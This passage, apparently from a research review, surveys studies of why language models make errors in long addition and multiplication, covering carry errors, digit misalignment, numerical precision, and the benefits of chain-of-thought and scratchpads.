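*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) provides another argument for an orderly procedure. In a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to follow instructions, Yan's probes could read the form of the sum by about layer 14, the carries and the total by about layer 19, and the separate digits of the total later still. In schoolbook addition, though, the carries come before the total, while here the two became readable at almost the same depth. The probes also show only that the information was present, and Yan does not claim that the model follows the human method.

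More recent work supports the idea that the model reuses the same parts. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as bare expressions, word problems and Python code. The form made a large difference to accuracy on multiplication. Llama 3 8B got 96.9% of the products right as code, 75.4% as bare expressions and 65.3% as word problems. Yet many of the most important neurons were the same in all three forms.

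Naganna and colleagues then took additions and subtractions that the model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' responses from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model uses the same mechanism for every form but sometimes fails to activate it properly. However, the copied responses came from late layers, where the model has already partly formed the answer, so they may simply have carried over the right answer, which makes the result weaker evidence than the 97% suggests.

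### Swapped numbers and unfamiliar symbols

Researchers can also look for a rule without examining the model's internals, by checking whether its answers fit one. Yan and colleagues (a different Yan from the one who studied layers) did this with the tests on reversed sums and unfamiliar symbols introduced in the previous section. Their prompts asked for step-by-step solutions, so the results concern what a model can do with written working and can't be used to choose between accounts of a single forward pass.

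For the first test, Yan and colleagues used 50,000 pairs of numbers and counted how often a model got A + B right but B + A wrong. Llama 3.1 8B did this for 13,324 pairs, or 27%, when it always chose the most probable token. This count mostly reflects the model's low accuracy, since it got only about 43% of all sums right. If it had answered each order independently at that rate, it would have got the first right and the second wrong in 0.43 × 0.57, or about 25%, of pairs.

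Yan and colleagues also tested the models on each sum ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Llama 3.3 70B, which got about 80% of sums right, solved one order and failed the other in all ten attempts for 1,771 pairs, or 3.5%. Repeated failures are harder to put down to chance, so the order itself must have mattered for those pairs.

The second test replaced the digits 0 to 9 with letters. The prompt gave the full addition table for the letters, two worked examples and instructions for carrying. The paper's headline figure was 7.5%, but scores varied between models. GPT-4o scored 9.6%, Gemini 2.0 Pro 14.2% and DeepSeek-V3 16.1%, though all three scored over 93% with ordinary digits.

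The length of the numbers explains part of the collapse. In one set of runs, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, got 55% of letter sums right when the numbers had one to three digits, but less than 1% at 18 to 20 digits. With ordinary digits, its accuracy fell only from 85% to 60%. So the model could follow the new table to some extent, but its accuracy dropped much more with length than it did with ordinary digits.

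The task was even harder when familiar digits took on new meanings, so that 0 might stand for 1, and accuracy on the shortest numbers dropped to 1.3%. Unlike the letters, the digits already had strong arithmetic associations that got in the way. This fits the accounts of the model's interior, in which the neurons and circles are tied to particular number tokens.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary sums raised its accuracy on them from 83% to 97% but left its accuracy on letter sums at zero. Fine-tuning it on letter sums raised its accuracy on those to 31%, but its accuracy on ordinary sums fell to zero.

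The failures with letters suggest that the model doesn't use an abstract rule that works for any symbols, but it could still use a general procedure that works for any number written in ordinary digits.

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, did better with the letters. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 56% of the letter sums right. A version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model got 27%, compared with 4% for Llama 3.3 70B, though it was about five percentage points less accurate with ordinary digits.

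## Why long addition and multiplication go wrong

A model writes a long answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left. Compare these two sums:

57,846 + 42,152 = 99,998

57,846 + 42,157 = 100,003

The questions differ only in the last digit, but their answers have no digit in common. A model that answers directly has to work out the units column before it can write the first digit.

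In both sums, the four columns on the left each add up to 9. Such a column passes on whatever carry it receives, so a 1 carried from the units travels all the way to the front. Long chains like this are rare. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 8 or less and never produce a carry, and 45 add up to 10 or more and always do. Only the ten pairs that add up to 9 depend on the column to their right. Checking one column to the right is therefore enough to determine the carry in 90% of cases, and checking two is enough in 99%. A model can get most short sums right without learning to follow a carry through a long chain of columns that add up to 9.

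### Errors near the carry threshold

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how a model handles carries that are nearly undecided. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model that uses one token per digit, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and recorded its internal lists of numbers as it wrote each digit of the answer.

For every digit they calculated a quantity they call the carry potential:

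Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. At the front of the first sum above, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 + 0.0009 + 0.00008 = 0.99998, so the carry is 0. In the second sum, Φ is 1.00003, so the carry is 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds the estimate down. If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong carry is

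P(error | Φ) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the fractional part of Φ and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Fitting this curve to Qwen's off-by-one errors gave a σ of about 0.05. At that value a carry with a potential of 0.5 almost never goes wrong, one at 0.95 goes wrong about 16% of the time, and one at 0.99998 is a coin toss. Qwen's error rate did spike near whole numbers and drop in between, and the curve accounted for 80% of the variation.

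The researchers also trained one probe to read the column's digit sum from the model's last layer and another to read the carry potential. Using the two probes to recompute suspicious digits raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. When the researchers supplied the true carry themselves, 96.0% of the recomputed digits were right, compared with 90.5% when they supplied the true column sum instead. The model seems to add up each column quite well but lose accuracy when it estimates the carry.

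Most of this evidence comes from one small model. But GPT-3.5 uses longer tokens, and nearly all its errors were also off-by-one errors when Singh and Strouse had it add numbers written with commas.

### What the leading models of 2025 got wrong

*AI-rithmetic*, a Google paper from February 2026, looked for such errors in much larger models and longer sums. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 27B. They drew 100 random pairs of numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, making 10,000 sums, and sent each model the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Other wordings did not give clearly better results. They marked leniently, ignoring commas and accepting any reply that contained the right answer.

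As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which stayed close to perfect. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The next section covers the version that could run code.

Most of the mistakes fit one of two patterns. In a misalignment error, the model in effect shifts one number left or right before adding. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum after a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass that test about 0.002% of the time.

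The other pattern involves a close carry. This happens when a column adds up to 9 or 10, including any incoming carry, so an error of one in the sum changes whether the model carries. If the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, the digit to the left comes out one too high, and if it fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10, that digit comes out one too low. Answering 39 to 10 + 19 is a close-carry error. The sum 199 + 199 = 398 has no close carry, despite the 9 in the answer, because its middle column adds up to 19.

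| Model | Errors that fit either pattern |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Most of Claude's mistakes were close-carry errors, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignments. A close-carry error usually left only a few digits wrong, whereas a misalignment made most of them wrong. Some models also wrote runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct answer and sometimes ran to thousands of digits.

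For long numbers, GPT-5 was consistently more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. Such numbers fill its three-digit tokens exactly, while a 61-digit number ends in a token with a single digit. These short final tokens seem to make misalignment more likely, so a 63-digit sum can be easier than a 61-digit one. Misalignments in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also followed a pattern that repeated every three digits, but those in the Gemini and Gemma models, which use single-digit tokens, did not.

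A model can match up the right digits and still not have learned a procedure that works for numbers of any length. For *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), researchers trained GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, on sums of numbers with up to six digits. With plain text as input, it got 30.2% of new sums of those lengths right and none of the longer ones. With a more structured input built around columns, it got 99.5% right at the trained lengths and 58.3% with one or two more digits, but only 1.4% with three or four more. This is not a fixed limit, since McLeish and colleagues showed that better-designed position signals can take a small model much further.

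### A fixed chance of error at each close carry

Close-carry errors look largely random. *AI-rithmetic* compares them with a simple model in which a language model has the same probability *p* of error at every close carry, whatever happened at the earlier ones. The chance of getting a sum with *n* close carries right is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 15, this gives 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. Close carries occur in roughly a fifth of columns, because 19 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9 or 10. A sum with 15 close carries is therefore typically about 75 digits long.

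To test the idea, the researchers took only sums with exactly 15 close carries and chose *p* for each language model to match its overall error rate on them. Since that match was built in, they tested the idea by checking where the first error fell. The simple model predicts that exactly *i* correct close carries come before it with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ. The prediction was often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several other language models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, near the units, where accuracy is generally higher.

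Under this formula, accuracy falls sharply as sums get longer. At *p* = 0.02, a model would get about 93% of 20-digit sums right, 68% of 100-digit sums and 2% of 1,000-digit sums. To get 95% of 1,000-digit sums right, it could make only about one error in every 3,700 close carries.

Wen and colleagues' account suggests that these errors come from imprecise estimates of carry potentials. If each estimate has its own random error, mistakes should cluster at close carries and be mostly independent of one another. In that case, *p* is only an average, because a potential of 0.99998 is much riskier than one of 0.91, though both come from a column that adds up to 9.

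### The same test on models of late 2026

Newer versions have replaced nearly all the models in *AI-rithmetic*. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested ten more recent models, mostly on 31 October 2026, with 20 problems at each of eleven sizes. The prompt asked for the exact integer. Nine of the models could reason at length before answering, within a limit of 32,768 tokens, so their scores don't measure direct answers. The table gives correct answers out of 20 at the harder sizes, and the total out of 220, for those nine.

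| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 15-digit products | 20-digit products | All 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 199 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 20 | 7 | 168 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 156 |
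| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 152 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 3 | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 121 |

The tenth model, the tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 23 problems right without a chain of thought and 3 with one. Each model tried each problem once, so chance could explain a difference of a few points.

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made no mistakes on sums of up to 100 digits or on any product. Most of the open models' failures, and nine of Gemini's 13, came from running out of tokens. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 failed, they gave complete answers that looked like their correct ones but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. A missed carry could explain one wrong digit, but hundreds probably come from dropping or repeating a digit, which shifts every digit after it.

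### How the digits of a product depend on one another

The strongest models can now multiply 20-digit numbers reliably when they work through the steps before answering. Multiplication is much harder for them when they must answer directly, and most research on why it fails concerns direct answers.

Number the digits of the two factors from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. The schoolbook method computes each digit c of the product as follows:

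sₖ = sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10, rounded down

Here rₖ is the carry out of column k, and the carry into the units column is 0. For 47 × 86, the calculation runs like this:

| Column k | Digit products | sₖ | With carry in | Digit cₖ | Carry out rₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 6 | 42 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 | 80 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
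| 2 | 4 × 8 | 32 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 4042.

When adding two numbers, each column has two digits and the carry is 0 or 1. When multiplying two four-digit numbers, the middle column has four digit products, and the carry out of it can reach 35. Each digit of the answer also depends on every digit product in its own column and in all the columns to its right. The units digit depends on one of the 16 products, the fourth digit from the right on ten, and the sixth on 15. The first digit depends on all 16 in principle, but a rough estimate is usually enough to find it. For example, if one number begins with 47 and the other with 86, their eight-digit product must begin with 40 or 41. The middle digits are the hardest because neither a single small product nor a rough estimate is enough to find them.

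### Faith and Fate

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) showed how much models could get right with such shortcuts. ChatGPT got 55% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and GPT-4 got 59%. To predict which parts of an answer a model could guess, the researchers calculated how much of the uncertainty about each output digit disappears once certain input digits are known. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit is closely related to their first digits. Models often got the first and last digits right even when the full product was wrong.

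Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering almost every pair of numbers up to sizes such as three by three digits and two by four. It solved new problems of those sizes almost perfectly but failed on larger ones. Training it on written solutions instead of bare answers gave the same result. Some small networks suddenly start to generalise long after they have fitted their training examples, so the researchers also kept training GPT-3 on bare answers for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000. It did no better on the larger sizes.

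They concluded that the models matched fragments of calculations they had seen in training instead of learning the procedure. They also suspected that writing one token after another imposes a basic limit that step-by-step solutions could not overcome. That broader claim is now out of date, since four models that write long chains of thought got all 120 of Mohsenvand's products right. The narrower finding still holds for the GPT-3 experiment, where training on small products did not give the model a method that worked on larger ones.

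### Why training misses the middle digits

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for the cause in a model small enough to analyze in detail. They trained a two-layer network on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. The network wrote the units digit first, so that each carry affected only digits it had yet to write. It got about 81% of the individual digits right but fewer than 1% of the complete products. A 12-layer version did no better. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with 2 billion parameters levelled off at 95%, so size can help without eliminating the errors.

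They trained a second two-layer network on examples that included the working. For 12 × 34, the working was 48, then 360, then the running sum 408. After each pass through the examples, they deleted eight more tokens of working, starting from the left, until only the question and the answer remained. This network reached 100% accuracy without writing out any working. The first network had the same design, so it could have represented a solution too, but it didn't learn one in training.

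Bai and colleagues tracked the first network's errors digit by digit during training. It learned the two rightmost digits and the leading digit almost at once, then the third digit from the right, but it never learned the remaining four. A probe could read the running total of a column, sₖ + rₖ₋₁, quite accurately from the successful network but not from the failed one. For 47 × 86, these totals are the 42, 84, 40 and 4 in the fourth column of the table. Each total contains everything the model needs from the digit columns to its right.

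They could also see how the successful network gathered this information. At various positions in the text, its first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products. Its second layer then collected the products it needed for the next digit of the answer. For the third digit from the right, these were a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, together with the products from lower places that contribute to the carry.

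Bai and colleagues retrained the two-layer network without any written working, but added a small component that had to predict the running total at each digit of the answer. Training penalised errors in this prediction as well as wrong digits. Accuracy rose to 99%. This is strong evidence that the original network failed because its training did not push it to keep track of the running total. As the researchers acknowledge, the method only works for a task whose intermediate steps someone already knows.

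### Is the distance in the problem or in the layout?

Bai and colleagues describe their result as a failure to learn long-range dependencies, which require the model to combine information from distant parts of the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disagrees. When a child multiplies on paper, each step involves two digits and a carry, all close together. Wei argues that the long distances appear only when someone writes the problem as a line of text and gives it to a model that must solve it in a fixed number of layers.

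As a demonstration, Wei multiplied binary numbers on a grid, with the product of digits aᵢ and bⱼ in row i and column j. At every step, each value outside the first column moves one row down and one column to the left, so products with the same place value end up in the same cell. Each cell in the first column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below. For 5 × 7 (101 × 111 in binary), the totals for the five place values are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, and carrying turns them into 100011, which is 35.

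Each cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours. Wei trained a network with 321 parameters to apply the same rule to every cell. Training used numbers of 2 to 6 bits and took 15 seconds. The network then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits, without an error. At that largest size, Wei tested 50 random pairs, each of which took about 4,100 steps.

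The result is impressive, but the network has to learn only the shifting and carrying. The grid already contains every digit product before the network starts, and in binary each product is 0 or 1. Wei has not tested decimal numbers, where the carry rule has many more cases, though the steps would still be local.

Wei also trained five other networks on the same grid, including three transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. All five learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on grids larger than those they had trained on. The layout was therefore not enough by itself. The successful network also saw only neighbouring cells and could run for as many steps as the numbers required. Wei's transformers read the grid as one long sequence, so the test can't show how much of their failure came from the architecture and how much from losing the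 grid layout. Wei regards layout and architecture as inseparable.

Mohsenvand's Sketchpad system applies a similar idea to decimal arithmetic with a real language model. An ordinary program lays a problem out on a sheet of cells and gives a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-0.8B three cells at a time. The model returns a digit, a carry and, in most procedures, the next operation. The program writes these down and moves on. The model has no access to its earlier steps beyond what is in those three cells.

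There are only 2,446 possible views, so Mohsenvand could check them all. The original model got 12 right, and the fine-tuned one got them all right. Using the proof checker Lean, Mohsenvand proved that a model that is correct on every view makes no mistakes on numbers of any length, provided that the surrounding program is correct. Mohsenvand also proved that if a model can also read its own earlier steps, as in a chain of thought, no finite set of tests can guarantee that it will stay correct on longer numbers. In the October comparison, Sketchpad answered all 220 problems, three more than GPT-6.1 Sol.

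The guarantee depends on a program that decides where the model looks next. In ordinary text, the model has to decide this for itself, which is a large part of the task. Sketchpad is therefore good evidence that a very small model can learn the individual steps of arithmetic, and that much of the difficulty comes from lining up the digits and keeping track of position.

### A space between the digits

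Putting spaces between digits is a much smaller change to the layout, but it can also make a large difference. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer networks on a million products of two four-digit numbers, with answers in the usual order and no written steps. With no separator between digits, the network got 1% of the products right. With a space token between them, three training runs reached 89%, 80% and 78%.

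Satariyan and colleagues suggest that spaces between digits help because a space has no value of its own, so the model can use its position to prepare the next digit. A model predicts each token at the position just before it, so without spaces, the same position has to represent one digit and predict the next.

The network did hold the carry there, as a position on a ring, similar to the circles on which larger models store digits. To check that the ring mattered, the researchers replaced the internal list at one of these spaces with the list from another problem, usually one with the same column sum but a different carry. For one middle digit, this made the network write the digit that matched the other carry up to 84% of the time. Because the column sums usually matched, the list could have held the running total, which Bai and colleagues trained their network to track with an extra signal,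 instead of the carry alone.

As in Bai and colleagues' experiment, the network learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last, and its remaining errors were almost always off by one. The researchers haven't shown why spaces help. Each space also gives the network an extra forward pass before the next digit and may make the columns easier to line up. They ran the version without spaces only once.

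### Wrong digits that stay even or odd

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested whether Wen and colleagues' account of addition also explains mistakes in multiplication. They gave five small language models 16,991 multiplication problems, from one digit by one digit to three by four, and required direct answers. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of them right. For two-digit products, its errors did not cluster where the carry potential was close to a whole number, and Wen and colleagues' curve fitted worse than a flat line. The potential also varies much more in multiplication, reaching 17 in 99 × 99, while it always stays below 3 when three numbers are added.

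Bolton and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen3.5-2B. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong and correct digits were both even or both odd in 92.7% of 3,542 cases, compared with about 44% expected by chance. If the model missed the tens digit of 4042, for example, it would be much more likely to write 4022 or 4062 than 4032. As in addition, most errors in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns were off by one (64% and 85%), though these columns had far fewer errors.

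The pattern fits the way models store numbers as positions on several circles, one of which distinguishes only odd from even. The model could get the position on the last-digit circle wrong but still get odd or even right. Bolton and colleagues have not looked inside the model to check this. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Llama and Gemma got fewer than 30% of the products right, so they may have been guessing too often to show any pattern. So far, the evidence for the effect comes from Qwen models and may not apply to language models in general.

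### Numerical precision

Another explanation is the limited precision of a model's internal numbers. Developers often store each number in 16, 8 or even 4 bits instead of 32 to save memory and time. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved how large a transformer with a fixed number of layers must be to do arithmetic at different levels of precision.

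| Task | Size needed when the number of bits stays fixed | Size needed when bits grow slowly with input length |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two n-digit numbers | grows at most like n² | constant |
| Adding many numbers | grows faster than any polynomial | constant |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | grows faster than any polynomial | grows at most like n² |

Feng and colleagues treat ordinary 32-bit numbers as an example of the right-hand column. Multiplying numbers or adding many of them requires a running tally, which soon becomes too large for a neuron that can distinguish only a few values. The network has to spread the tally over many neurons, and the number of neurons it needs grows very quickly.

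Their experiments broadly agree. Small networks with three or five layers added two numbers of up to 32 digits with more than 94% accuracy at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. In decimal multiplication, the 16-bit networks did worse than the 32-bit ones starting at three digits with three layers and at four digits with five layers. Reducing Llama 3.1 8B's precision from 16 bits to 4 lowered its accuracy at adding three numbers by nearly 20% as the numbers grew longer.

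The theorems describe what happens as numbers grow without limit and don't predict the length at which a particular model will fail. They also prove only that a large enough network exists, not that training will find it.

### Which explanations are compatible

Low precision is compatible with Bai and colleagues' explanation because Feng and colleagues ask whether a network could do the calculation at all, while Bai and colleagues ask whether ordinary training would teach it to. Low precision did not cause the failure on four-digit numbers, since the same two-layer design succeeded once the training changed. On much longer numbers, either low precision or ordinary training could cause a model to fail, and a model that avoids both problems can still misalign the digits.

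Wen and colleagues' noise account fits the close-carry errors in *AI-rithmetic* and perhaps the off-by-one errors in the leading columns of products. It does not explain why Qwen's wrong tens digits stay even or odd, so it is not a general theory of arithmetic errors.

Bai and colleagues and Wei both accept that a transformer reading a line of digits has to bring together distant information and usually fails to learn how, but they disagree on whether to fix the training or the layout. Bai and colleagues' extra signal got a transformer to 99% without changing the layout, which suggests that the layout doesn't have to change. But Bai and colleagues, like Satariyan and colleagues, report results only for four-digit numbers, the size they trained on, while Wei's network and Sketchpad kept working on numbers hundreds of digits long.

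## Writing out the steps and running code

Most of the failures so far came from models that had to answer immediately. A model that can write out steps first has a much easier task, even with the same design. In the earlier example, 47 × 86 = 4042, three-digit tokens split the answer into 404 and 2, so a model that answers directly must get three digits right in its first forward pass. If it first writes 47 × 80 = 3760, then 47 × 6 = 282, and then adds the two, each pass does only a small part of the calculation.

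Each extra token gives the model another pass through all its layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each token it writes becomes input to the first layer of the next pass, so a chain of twenty tokens allows up to 20 × 96 = 1,920 layers of sequential computation. The model can also reuse its partial results, because once 3760 is in the text, attention can read it like any number in the question.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

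Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved that for some calculations the extra passes are necessary. (Guhao Feng also led the work on numerical precision in the previous section.) Their main example is an expression with brackets and many operations. To keep every number to one token, they let results wrap around at a prime number, as hours wrap around at twelve. With the prime 11, a written solution looks like this:

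3 × (7 + 6) − 4 = 3 × 2 − 4 = 6 − 4 = 2

Each step carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression.

The negative result is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering directly, will at some expression length be unable to answer every expression correctly. This holds even if its width, the length of its internal lists, grows as fast as any polynomial in the length of the expression. The proof compares the transformer with a circuit of logic gates. With a fixed number of layers, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class solvable by shallow circuits, while evaluating expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class solvable by deeper circuits. The theorem therefore assumes that the two classes differ, which theorists widely believe.

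Long chains of operations that depend on one another are hard for a network with few layers, more because of the order of the work than the amount. An outer operation has to wait for the inner ones, and such a network can do many operations in parallel but few in sequence. Multiplying two long numbers doesn't run into this limit, because the precision theorems in the previous section show that a network with a fixed number of layers and moderate width can do it.

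A transformer with five layers, five attention heads per layer and a fixed width can write out a correct solution to an arithmetic expression of any length. Attention finds the next operation and copies the unfinished part, and the small feed-forward networks look up the result. Feng, Zhang and colleagues describe the network's effective depth as growing with the number of tokens it writes.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) supports this with a second theoretical argument, that longer chains let a network of constant depth and precision solve a larger class of problems. In its experiments on four arithmetic problems, the models could not solve the three inherently serial ones without written steps.

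A proof that a suitable network exists doesn't show that training will find it, so Feng, Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks on a million examples per task. With written steps, three layers were enough for almost perfect accuracy on expressions with four to six operations. Networks that had to give only the answer did much worse, even with five layers. Networks trained on written steps were still over 95% accurate when 30% of their training solutions lacked a step and contained a wrong token.

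A network trained on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well on 16, 17 and 18. This is some evidence that it learned a procedure, but as *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) notes, three extra operations is a small increase. Writing out the steps makes it possible for a model to learn a general method, but it may still learn one that works only near the lengths it has seen.

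### Scratchpads

Researchers at Google had already tried the idea on real language models. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, started from an odd contrast. Large models could write simple programs, yet they often failed to predict what those programs would output. They proposed letting the model write intermediate results in a scratchpad before the final answer. For 29 + 57, the training text contained these lines:

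| Text the model learns to write | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The problem, with no carry yet |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1 |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, with nothing to carry |
| 0 8 6 | The last carry, followed by the digits |
| 8 6 | The answer |

Carrying goes from right to left, but a model writes numbers from left to right. A scratchpad removes this conflict because the model works out the units first, as a child does on paper, and writes the answer only when every digit is already in the text.

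Writing out the steps also limits the spread of small errors. In Wen and colleagues' account, a carry inside a forward pass is an estimate that can be slightly off. On the scratchpad, the model has to write a 0 or a 1, and if it writes the right one, the imprecision doesn't affect later steps.

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits, with and without a scratchpad for writing out intermediate steps. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad learned the task, but even the largest model without one did not. On additions of nine- and ten-digit numbers, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily with size.

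Scratchpads helped with other calculations too, though the models still made many errors. In one test, models had to evaluate a polynomial such as −7*x*² + 7*x* + 5 at *x* = 1. With four worked examples in the prompt, a model with 137 billion parameters got 8.8% right without a scratchpad and 20.1% with one. For a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%. On short artificial Python programs, where the scratchpad listed each line as it ran and the value of each variable, it raised the fine-tuned 137-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 20% to 41.5%.

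Writing out the steps lowered accuracy in one early experiment. When Nye and colleagues trained on only 374 programming tasks written by people, the model with a scratchpad predicted the right output for 5% of test tasks, compared with 10% for the model without one. A long trace has more places to go wrong, and the model had seen too few examples to write one reliably. The scratchpad model did better once the researchers added more training traces, including traces of programs that the model itself had written.

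### Steps from a prompt alone

Nye and colleagues relied mostly on fine-tuning. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that a large enough model needs no further training. (This is a different Wei from the one who multiplied numbers on a grid.) They wrote a prompt containing eight short word problems with worked solutions, followed by a new question. The control prompt had the same problems with only the final answers. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade school word problems described in the next section.

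| Model | Parameters | Bare answers (%) | Worked solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |

Small models did slightly worse when they wrote out the steps, because their solutions were fluent but made no sense. Only the larger models improved, and they improved most on problems with several operations. On MultiArith, a set of word problems with more than one step, writing out the steps raised PaLM 540B's score from 42.2% to 94.7%. On a set of one-step problems, it scored 94.1% with or without the steps.

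To find out why the steps helped, Wei and colleagues varied the prompt for LaMDA 137B. In one version, the examples had only dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation. The dots gave the model extra forward passes but no partial results to read back, and accuracy stayed at 6.4%. Putting the explanation after the answer gave 6.1%, so the explanation has to come first to help. Asking only for an equation gave 5.4%. Turning a story directly into an equation was apparently too hard, although the same prompt helped on some easier sets of problems.

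Wei and colleagues then read 50 of LaMDA 137B's wrong solutions and asked what it would take to correct each one.

| Correction needed | Share of wrong solutions |
|---|---|
| Redo the arithmetic | 8% |
| Put the right numbers into the equations | 16% |
| Add one missing step | 22% |
| Rewrite a large part of the solution | 54% |

One solution in the first group gave 3 × 25 × 8 as 300 instead of 600. One in the second multiplied 15 hours a week by an hourly wage of 30 dollars instead of by the 50 weeks in the year. Another 34% of the solutions contained wrong arithmetic alongside some other mistake, so arithmetic errors were common but seldom the only mistake. Most of the large repairs involved a misreading of the question.

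When the model's answer was right, its reasoning almost always was too. Among 50 correct answers, Wei and colleagues found at most two that the model had reached by chance. They caution that this holds for questions with numerical answers, because a model can much more easily reach the right answer through faulty reasoning when there are only two or four choices.

### Every step can fail

If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets a five-step solution right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and a twenty-step solution right about 36% of the time. To get 95% of twenty-step solutions right, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. *AI-rithmetic* applied the same formula to close carries, with columns in place of steps.

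Smaller steps are more reliable, but a solution needs more of them, so how it is divided matters a great deal. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained a six-layer network to write out all four basic operations. Twenty times as much training brought addition and subtraction to 100% on a small test, but raised multiplication and division only from 0% to 8%.

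Kasliwal then rewrote the division format, which had made the network guess large parts of the quotient. In the new format, the network worked one digit at a time. For 324 ÷ 6, it divided 32 by 6 to get 5 with 2 left over, brought down the 4, and divided 24 by 6 to get 4, giving 54. Accuracy on single-digit division rose from 4.0% to 86.7% on a test of 4,000 problems. Kasliwal also changed the order of the training material, teaching addition first and division last, so the new format may not account for all of the improvement.

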